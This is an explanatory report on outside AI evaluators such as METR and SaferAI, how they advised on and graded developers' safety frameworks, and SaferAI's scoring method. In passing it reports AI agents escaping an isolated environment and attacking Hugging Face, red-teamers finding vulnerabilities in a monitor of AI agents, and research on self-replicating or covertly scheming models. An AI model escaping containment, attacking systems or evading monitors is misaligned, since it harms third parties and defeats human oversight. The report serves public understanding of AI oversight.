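# Third-party AI risk evaluators and their influence on developers' safety frameworks

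## Who are the outside evaluators, and what is a safety framework?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most of these developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and respond to severe risks from its models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test the models, grade the policies and check the evidence behind developers' safety claims. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

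### One rule, from threshold to decision

The biology rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates how such a policy works. It starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it can give a novice, someone with only basic technical training in the field, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with what the same novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year stays below the threshold.

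OpenAI cannot test this by having novices build weapons, so it uses proxy tests. Domain experts write questions that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. OpenAI also checks whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online. It decides in advance which scores will indicate that a model may have reached the threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker may find a way past the refusals. Even then, OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order slower work, such as expert consultations, laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside evaluator.

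Before releasing a model that crosses the threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards in place to lower the risk. Its examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it and limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI also requires tighter security while the model is in development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects. A board committee oversees those decisions.

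The "Critical" threshold, which is above "High", covers capabilities that open a new route to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches this threshold needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

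### Why a developer's own verdict invites a check

Everyone in that chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The company wrote the threshold, picks the tests, interprets the scores and makes the decision. A finding of danger is against its commercial interests, because it must then delay a product or spend more on safeguards.

How a developer interprets its framework can determine whether it has to halt work. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Under the framework, it was up to OpenAI to decide whether this put Astra at the threshold and so triggered the halt. The company called its assessment preliminary and paused only the Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI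 locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days after the announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* explained that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023.

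OpenAI may have acted in good faith. It disclosed the finding itself, and it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But outsiders had little way to tell whether "cannot rule out" was a cautious or a generous reading of the evidence.

Outsiders are also useful because they may know more than the developer about a field such as biology, and they think of ways to probe a model that its makers did not, as NPR noted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave another reason in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said most of the research happens inside the companies, so policymakers and other outsiders struggle to see how fast the models are improving.

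Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. A safety framework also doesn't guarantee that a developer will ask outsiders to test a model. OpenAI, for example, promises independent testing of a model's capabilities only if it thinks a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible".

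### METR, SaferAI and the others

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began in 2022, when Beth Barnes left OpenAI after three years as a researcher. She told TIME in 2024 that she thought a neutral third party should develop tests of AI models. She also said that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to advocate for safety more effectively from outside. Barnes started alone, under the name ARC Evals, within the Alignment Research Center, an AI-safety organisation. The group became an independent nonprofit in December 2023 and took its present name.

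METR had 20 employees by March 2024. A Business Standard profile in September 2026 gave a figure of about 35, with Barnes as chief executive and Chris Painter as president. In November 2026, METR's staff page listed 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. This is tiny for an organisation that works with several of the largest AI companies, and Barnes has blamed a shortage of qualified people more than a lack of money. Donations fund METR, and its *Updates* in August 2026 reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. It takes no payment from AI companies, though it uses their models for free.

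METR first tested whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, buying computing power and running more copies of itself. Barnes chose this partly because it required less specialist knowledge than biosecurity testing, and partly because people could not simply turn off an AI system that could act fully independently. The group later widened its focus to autonomous work in general. METR now says it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Losing control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. METR also helped shape the frameworks themselves through a proposal for "responsible scaling policies" that it published in September 2023.

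METR's relationship with the companies was informal for years. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early tests with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and says METR did not yet have formal arrangements with access commitments. By November 2026, METR had signed an agreement with OpenAI to assess models and monitoring from inside the company, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

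SaferAI, a French nonprofit, applies risk management to AI, as other hazardous industries do to decide how much danger is acceptable and how to stay within that limit. It examines whether a developer has a sound procedure for managing risk, while METR mostly examines what a model can do. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, previously co-founded EffiSciences, which trains people in responsible AI. He also works as a technical expert with the international and European standards bodies ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC. A Singapore government page, SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), listed him as chief executive in April 2025, while an undated OECD.AI profile, *Siméon Campos*, lists him as founder and board member. The managing director, Henry Papadatos, led the work on SaferAI's ratings of AI developers and is building a framework to connect current AI practice with the methods of older industries, according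 to his OECD.AI profile, *Henry Papadatos*.

Five other names recur in this field:

- Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators.
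- The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and the only governmental body among the seven organisations described here. It is also one of METR's partners and one of its funders.

### Five kinds of work

People often call all of this "auditing" or "evaluation", which hides large differences in what the evaluator gets to see.

| Work | What the evaluator receives | What it produces |
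|---|---|---|
| Advising on a framework's text | The published policy, or a draft if the developer shares one | Proposals and comments |
| Grading a framework | Public documents, plus answers from companies that choose to reply | Scores and rankings |
| Testing models and safeguards | Access to a model or a monitoring system, for days or weeks | Test results, in a report or a summary |
| Reviewing risk evidence | The developer's risk report, and sometimes internal data and interviews with staff | A written review, often with redactions |
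| Investigating incidents | Records of what the AI agents did and how they reasoned | An account of what happened and why |

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Redactions are passages that the evaluator removes before publication because the developer requests or requires it.

None of these jobs comes with a power to compel the developer. What differs is how easily the company can get in the way. It can ignore an adviser at no visible cost, unless the adviser publishes the advice. METR did so in October 2025, when it put out its recommendations on the safety experiments for OpenAI's gpt-oss models together with an account of OpenAI's follow-up, as its *Updates* record. (That advice concerned the experiments under the framework and not its wording; the line between advising and testing is not always sharp.)

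Graders need the least permission of the outside evaluators, because a company cannot stop them from grading it. The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank that ranks AI companies on safety, graded nine of them in July 2026 even though Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek had not answered its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral came last, and replied that the method did not suit its approach to building models. Because graders see mainly what companies choose to disclose, a low score may reflect either poor practice or poor disclosure.

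Evaluators depend on the developer for access to the model. Before Astra's release, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days for a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its public release. SecureBio got four days and reduced the scope of its work, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Some tests target a safeguard instead of a model. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

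Reviewers of risk evidence see much more, but on terms that leave the company considerable control. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR could publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates. When METR assessed several developers earlier that year, it even offered them a "silent exit option". METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that relying on good working relationships with the companies had influenced that choice.

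An investigator starts work after an incident and needs records that may exist only at the developer. The main example so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. METR also published a list of the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might require, but METR has no authority to demand that access.

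NPR reported in October 2026 that no law yet required developers to submit to third-party evaluation. Days earlier, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a White House document in which they voluntarily agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that an evaluator's real choice is which terms to accept.

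## How did outside advice shape the text of the frameworks?

Outside evaluators had their clearest influence on safety frameworks before most of the frameworks existed. On 26 September 2023, ARC Evals, the group that became METR, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which proposed what AI developers should promise in advance about dangerous models. Anthropic had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, with ARC Evals' help. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

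### The 2023 proposal

ARC Evals wanted developers to keep their protective measures ahead of their models' dangerous capabilities. Each developer would state which capabilities it could handle safely with the protections it already had. If its models went past that point, it would stop deploying them, or stop building more capable ones, until the protections caught up. A good policy would cover five things:

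- Limits: the specific observations about a model that would make it unsafe to continue.
- Protections: the measures the developer relies on to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs in time.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly.
- Accountability: how outsiders can verify that the developer keeps its commitments, criticise the policy, and see that nobody changes it in haste or in secret.

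One example in the post is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. ARC Evals wrote that the developer would need to make sure that no user, including its own staff, could get that help from the model, and that no one could steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

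The other main example came from ARC Evals' own research on AI that can replicate itself, an ability it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". ARC Evals feared that such systems could spread like computer worms and, with a few human helpers, become impractical to shut down. For more extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, it thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

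ARC Evals hoped its proposal would win over people who disagreed about the danger. Someone who wanted a moratorium would get a halt once dangerous abilities appeared, and someone who thought the fears premature would see work continue as long as they didn't. ARC Evals said its case held only if the evaluations were accurate enough, and admitted that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the warning signs without constant false alarms. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, a developer can follow its policy and still go past the limit.

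ARC Evals also saw that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. It therefore suggested an exception that would let a developer continue past its limits if it judged the risk from its competitors unacceptable and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

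ARC Evals did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. It described the policies as practice for later standards, audits and laws, and said it did not intend them to replace regulation. It revised that passage in October 2023 after readers worried that the post would give the opposite impression.

### Anthropic's first policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and described its commitments as in the spirit of the framework that ARC Evals was developing with Paul Christiano, the founder of its parent organisation. In its announcement, Anthropic also credited ARC Evals with originating the idea. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the September post revealed that ARC Evals had helped write the policy. The post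 as edited in October mentions only consultations with "several parties", so Anthropic's thanks are better evidence of ARC Evals' role.

Anthropic was most specific about the tests for autonomy. Its policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. A model would reach ASL-3, the level above Anthropic's models of the time, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. The threshold for replication was a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks, and reaching it could require Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic wrote that it had developed these evaluations in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

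All five of ARC Evals' components have a counterpart in the policy. Anthropic would test its models every three months and each time "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better methods as extra computing power. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, aiming to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a test and the next level's security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company could resume training after designing a better one. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed it, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

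Anthropic's emergency exception also resembles the one in ARC Evals' post, though it is narrower. The company could loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would have to consult governments first and make its case public as far as possible. Neither organisation has explained the resemblance, so any contribution by ARC Evals to this passage is undocumented.

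Anthropic's policy differs from ARC Evals' proposal in how it handles outside scrutiny. ARC Evals had asked how people outside the company could verify that it was keeping its commitments. Anthropic listed eight procedural commitments, including board approval for changes, a staff member responsible for the policy, and public test results where possible, but none gave an outside organisation the job of checking compliance. By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a section on external review that covered the choice of reviewers, their access and the contents of their reviews. ARC Evals had raised the question almost three years earlier, but that alone doesn't show its advice produced the new section.

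ARC Evals was only one of several outside influences on the first version of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. To develop its security measures, it consulted researchers who were writing a report for RAND, an American research institute, on protecting model weights. It also cited policy proposals from Britain, the European Union and the United States.

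### From one company to twelve

Governments were already discussing responsible scaling when ARC Evals' post appeared. The post refers to a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator. The British government later promoted the idea as "responsible capability scaling". In its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed this and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

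Many more companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed at the summit to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. When METR first compared the published frameworks, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024), there were three. The December 2025 edition counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

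An undated copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the published texts, covers the remaining signatories. 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So twelve of the twenty companies had kept this part of the promise.

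This timing suggests that the Seoul pledge did more than private advice to get companies to publish. ARC Evals and Anthropic had shown what such a document could contain, but most companies wrote theirs only after promising governments that they would. METR's contribution to the Seoul text is less clear. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic's acknowledgement supports that, but the use of the same concept in the Seoul text doesn't show who drafted the commitments.

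METR's December survey counts the frameworks that contain each of nine elements. These elements correspond roughly to the five components of the original 2023 proposal, so the counts are a way to check how much of the proposal remains in the frameworks.

| Component proposed in 2023 | Closest elements in METR's survey | Frameworks with the element, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
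| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Evaluation | Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| Evaluation | A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Accountability | A process for updating the policy | 12 |

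Every company promised safeguards, some form of oversight and a way to update its framework. But four of the twelve frameworks had no conditions for halting development, which were central to the 2023 proposal. Five had no commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, and without such testing a developer may never discover that its model has reached a threshold.

These counts also make the companies look better than they should, because METR recorded only whether an element was present, not its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks that same month and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

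The dangers that companies track have also shifted. ARC Evals gave autonomous replication a central place in 2023, but in December 2025 METR listed it among the concerns that only some companies covered. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Magic was the only company in METR's overview to name "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a category. The phrase is ARC Evals' own and is more distinctive than anything the frameworks share about biology. Its use shows that ARC Evals' vocabulary reached Magic's policy, though Magic could have read the post rather than received direct advice.

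Companies have published new policies and revisions since that survey. METR's *Published company policies*, a later version of its list, includes five new versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026, from 3.0 in February to 3.4. OpenAI has also published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is not among METR's twelve but doesn't add a company, since METR had already counted OpenAI. METR had not published another edition of the survey by early November 2026.

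### Private advice and public models

METR also advises companies directly. In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), written for the US government that March, METR said it had "advised many of the leading AI developers" on setting up their frameworks, but it didn't name them. On its website, METR invites other developers to contact it for the same kind of support.

Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have publicly acknowledged METR's help. METR's own description suggests it has other clients, but outsiders can't tell who they are, what METR recommended or which recommendations a company rejected. METR's list of publications includes its advice on OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, but no comparable account of its advice on a framework's wording. Outsiders would need drafts from before and after the advice to measure what it changed.

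In its public *Common Elements* surveys, METR takes an element such as capability thresholds, explains its purpose and quotes the relevant passages from each company. Someone drafting a threshold for biological weapons can thus see that Anthropic refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", while Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Microsoft sorts the same risk into four levels, from low to critical. METR updated the survey in November 2024, March 2025 and December 2025, and the last of these editions also quotes relevant passages of European guidance and Californian law.

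METR doesn't rank the companies in these surveys, and it warns that listing a policy is not an endorsement. But a drafter can still learn from its nine elements what a framework normally contains. A company that leaves out conditions for halting development can see from METR's table that eight others included them. Some companies may have added passages for this reason, but the surveys cover only what the texts contain, not why companies included it.

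METR has also written template frameworks for companies to adapt. One of them, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones. Such a company would first compare its models' scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming with a ceiling set below the best results of early 2024. It would do the same with tests related to biology, cyberattacks and AI research. As long as the scores stayed under the ceilings, and the company did no special training on chemical or biological data, it could skip more demanding work.

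Once a model exceeded any ceiling, the company would have to test it for dangerous capabilities, with an effort comparable to what a malicious actor holding the weights might make. Before training a larger model, it would have to write a safety case, an argument that the next step would not cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards. An outside organisation would have to approve the safety case and would share in the final decision on which dangerous capabilities the company could rule out. Another yearly external audit would cover compliance with the whole policy.

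This is a much stronger role for outsiders than Anthropic had accepted in 2023. But METR left each company to fill in most of the important details, including the ceilings, thresholds and choice of auditor, so two companies could copy the same template and end up with very different policies.

METR may also have taken ideas from companies. Its model calls for a new round of thorough tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, the same interval Anthropic chose in 2023. METR could have taken the interval from Anthropic, or both could have taken it from their earlier discussions, so similar wording doesn't show who influenced whom.

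### Templates after the EU Code of Practice

In 2025 METR began to build its example frameworks around the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet duties under European law. In April it produced a version based on the code's third draft, which it revised during the year as the code was finalized. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from August, draws mainly on the code and secondarily on *Common Elements*.

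Under the older approach, a company checks whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold. Under the August version, it first identifies the "systemic risks" its model could pose, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. It must always consider four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines a series of tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and the safeguards each tier requires. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The process still includes capability tests, but it now also includes procedures for reporting serious incidents, assigning responsibility to staff and monitoring a model after release.

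METR filled in some of the tiers with its own suggestions. One tier for AI research begins when a model succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours. This threshold is a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, which is the kind of measurement METR specialises in. METR stressed that the code did not prescribe these tiers and that the suggested safeguards might prove insufficient.

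By November METR had added requirements from SB 53, a California law under which large developers must publish and follow a framework. The November version has a key that distinguishes passages based on the European code, passages based on the California law, and METR's additions from practice elsewhere. METR also added a section on risk reports for models that a company uses internally. The new version calls for lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, instead of at the fourfold increase in the pre-frontier model.

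The role of outsiders also changed. METR's summary of the August version lists independent external assessments of models among the company's accountability measures, which "may inform decisions" on whether to proceed. A third party would also have to approve the safety case for the AI research tier. According to the November summary, the company gives outside evaluators access to its most capable model versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than another. Access lets evaluators find problems, but it gives them less power than the approval over further training in the pre-frontier model.

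METR's warnings about the draft grew stronger over the same months. In August it wrote that the draft did not necessarily represent its idea of a good framework. In November it wrote that it did not believe the draft was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the text if regulation did not require it. A company that copied the draft almost word for word could therefore end up with a policy that METR considers inadequate.

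METR released these drafts into the public domain, so a company can copy them without credit, which makes their influence hard to trace. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "systemic risk analysis", a phrase that could have come from METR's text or from the European code. Once METR and the companies were all working from the same rules, shared wording was much weaker evidence of METR's influence than it would have been in 2023.

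### G42 as a test case

G42 published its framework in February 2025. The company credits a collaboration with METR and SaferAI in its summary of the framework, and says in its press release that their insights "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies". This is good evidence that both organisations took part and that the advice covered governance and risk mitigation. G42 did not publish their comments or attribute any passage to either of them.

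Under the framework, G42 tests its models for dangerous capabilities in biology and cyberattacks throughout their development and use. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which G42 ranks on two four-step scales, one for deployment and one for security against theft and unauthorised access. The second step of the deployment scale includes real-time monitoring and filtering of users' requests. At the lowest step of the security scale, G42 considers a model safe enough that the company might release it openly. At the third step, it requires encryption and makes several people share control of access.

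The public announcements made the framework sound broader than it was. The press release lists autonomous decision-making among the risks with thresholds, and The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) likewise reported that G42 would examine autonomous operation, among other areas. But the list METR quotes from the framework contains only biology and cyberattacks. G42's summary mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible future additions.

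G42's written framework is more complete than most. It is one of only six in METR's December survey that contain all nine common elements, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. G42 is much less prominent than those five companies, so the completeness of its framework may well reflect METR's advice. But METR also chose the nine elements, so a company that followed its advice would be likely to do well in its survey.

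A closer comparison with METR's pre-frontier model turns up some similarities and several differences:

| | G42's framework | METR's pre-frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Biology and cyberattacks; others may follow | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| First check | Tests throughout a model's life | Cheap tests with fixed ceilings, then thorough tests |
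| Safeguards | Two four-step scales | Requirements attached to each threshold |
| Oversight inside the company | A governance board | A committee and a named person |
| Outside check | Annual external reviews | A yearly compliance audit, plus approval before further scaling |
| Publication | The framework and an annual transparency report | Test scores and capability reports for released models |

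The annual outside check is the closest match. G42 planned to use it alongside internal audits to confirm that it was following its framework, and METR's model includes a yearly audit for the same purpose. ARC Evals had pressed for some kind of outside verification since 2023, so it is reasonable to suspect that METR proposed the check. But SaferAI also advised on governance and could equally have proposed it. METR's model is undated, and the newest work it cites is from December 2024, so METR may have finished it before or after G42's text appeared.

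The biological threshold is weaker evidence. G42 would act if a model enabled someone with only introductory experience in biology to develop a weapon, or helped design a new weapon that could do much more damage. METR's model also covers both help for people without expertise and more dangerous weapons in expert hands. But Magic and Microsoft wrote similar thresholds, so G42 could have found the idea in several places. Similarly, Anthropic's 2023 policy already separated deployment from security.

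G42's summary has no equivalent of the two most unusual parts of METR's model: low-effort tests and fixed ceilings for companies behind the frontier, and an outside organisation whose approval a company needs before training a more powerful model. If METR suggested either, G42 did not adopt it in the form METR proposed.

SaferAI's contribution is harder to identify. G42's board, audits and records of risk assessments fit the risk-management tradition that SaferAI draws on, but they are also common features of corporate governance. The summary doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, which SaferAI's approach would set first. The board's leader is also a company insider, identified by The National as Andrew Jackson, G42's chief responsible AI officer.

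Of the two advisers G42 jointly credited, one had originated the idea of responsible scaling policies and the other, SaferAI, was run by a public critic of it. A topic page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI-safety researchers, lists a post by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, titled "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong" (elifland, 2023). G42's finished text has features that would suit either view, and without the drafts outsiders can't tell whether the two organisations agreed on it or G42 chose between them.

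G42 promised to implement the framework in stages, setting up the governance board and basic security in the first six months, expanding its safeguards and adversarial testing in the next six, and continuously improving after a year. On that schedule, the first annual review and transparency report should have been due around February 2026. G42's summary page has the framework for download but no transparency report, and it names no external reviewer.

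G42 may still have kept its promise. It committed only to "engage in" external reviews, not to publish the results, so a review could have taken place privately. It may also have published a report elsewhere. But METR and SaferAI's documented contribution ends with the February 2025 text, and G42 has not yet shown on that page that the checks described in the text took place.

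## How does SaferAI grade frameworks, and what do the grades show?

SaferAI has rated AI companies since October 2024. It helped G42 write its framework and later graded it, along with the frameworks of eleven other developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, whose latest version dates from March 2026 or later, gives the fullest account of SaferAI's method. In that paper, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median company scored 18%.

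### From 65 criteria to one percentage

SaferAI took its ideal of a good framework from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and combined it with practices that AI companies had already developed. It then broke the ideal down into 65 criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: how the company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how each could lead to harm.
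- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would warn it that a model exceeds that level.
- Risk treatment: which safeguards the company will use, and how it will check that they work.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object, and who checks the decisions.

The second dimension depends on two ideas from risk management, risk tolerance and key risk indicators. A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. SaferAI's example is a chance of less than 1% a year of causing more than $500 million in damage. A company can't measure this risk directly from a model, so it also needs a key risk indicator, which is a measurable proxy for the level of risk. The indicator is usually a model's result on a test of a dangerous capability, and a capability threshold is a limit on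 such an indicator.

A third term, key control indicator, refers to a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. SaferAI wants companies to pair the risk and control indicators in advance. If a model crosses the limit on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a set level on the control indicator, or the company has to stop development or deployment until they do. The company should also show that meeting both limits would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

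Raters give each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the company could hardly do better. A statement that the company "may consider" something earns less than a promise to do it.

Meta's score for risk tolerance, the highest of any company, shows how this works. Meta got 75% for describing in words the catastrophes it wants to prevent, 10% for a hope that researchers would learn to quantify risks, and 0 for a fully numerical tolerance. These three criteria count equally, so together they come to 28%. Meta got 0 for the process of setting its tolerance, which includes consulting regulators or the public. The definition counts for 80% and the process for 20%:

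0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 0% = 22%

Risk tolerance makes up 35% of its dimension, which makes up a quarter of the total, so this item contributes about two of Meta's 21 points. A company that defines its risk tolerance only in words can earn at most a third of the marks for the definition. OpenAI states how many deaths or how much damage it counts as severe harm, but it got only 10% on the second criterion because it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept.

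### The scores of the twelve companies

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
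| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Composite of best practices | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

SaferAI built the composite in the last row by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. It includes Anthropic's testing schedule, Amazon's three pages on security, OpenAI's advisory group and G42's risk committee, and would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI concludes that most companies could do much better by copying commitments their peers have already published.

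That is probably too hopeful, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leaders in model capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). SaferAI acknowledges that a company with weaker models can promise more because it may never have to act on the promise.

The medians for the four dimensions range only from 16% to 21%, but the composite's scores vary more. It scores highest on governance, where other industries have long used committees, risk officers and audits, and lowest on analysis and evaluation. SaferAI's explanation is that good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them, whereas good ways to measure AI risk may not exist yet.

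Nearly all the frameworks share some gaps. Nine companies scored 0% on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored 10% or less. No company set a firm numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on a model's refusals. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored at least 50% for their promises to halt when safeguards fall short.

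The frameworks also promise little to outside evaluators. Anthropic promised a third-party compliance review about once a year but limited it to procedure, so the reviewer would not judge whether the safeguards work. All twelve companies scored 0 on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### How firm the numbers are

Four researchers scored the frameworks. One first scored identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. The other two then reviewed every score for consistency, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This should catch careless mistakes, but it is a weaker check than having two people score the same text separately, because the reviewers could see the first rater's score. SaferAI doesn't report how often raters agreed.

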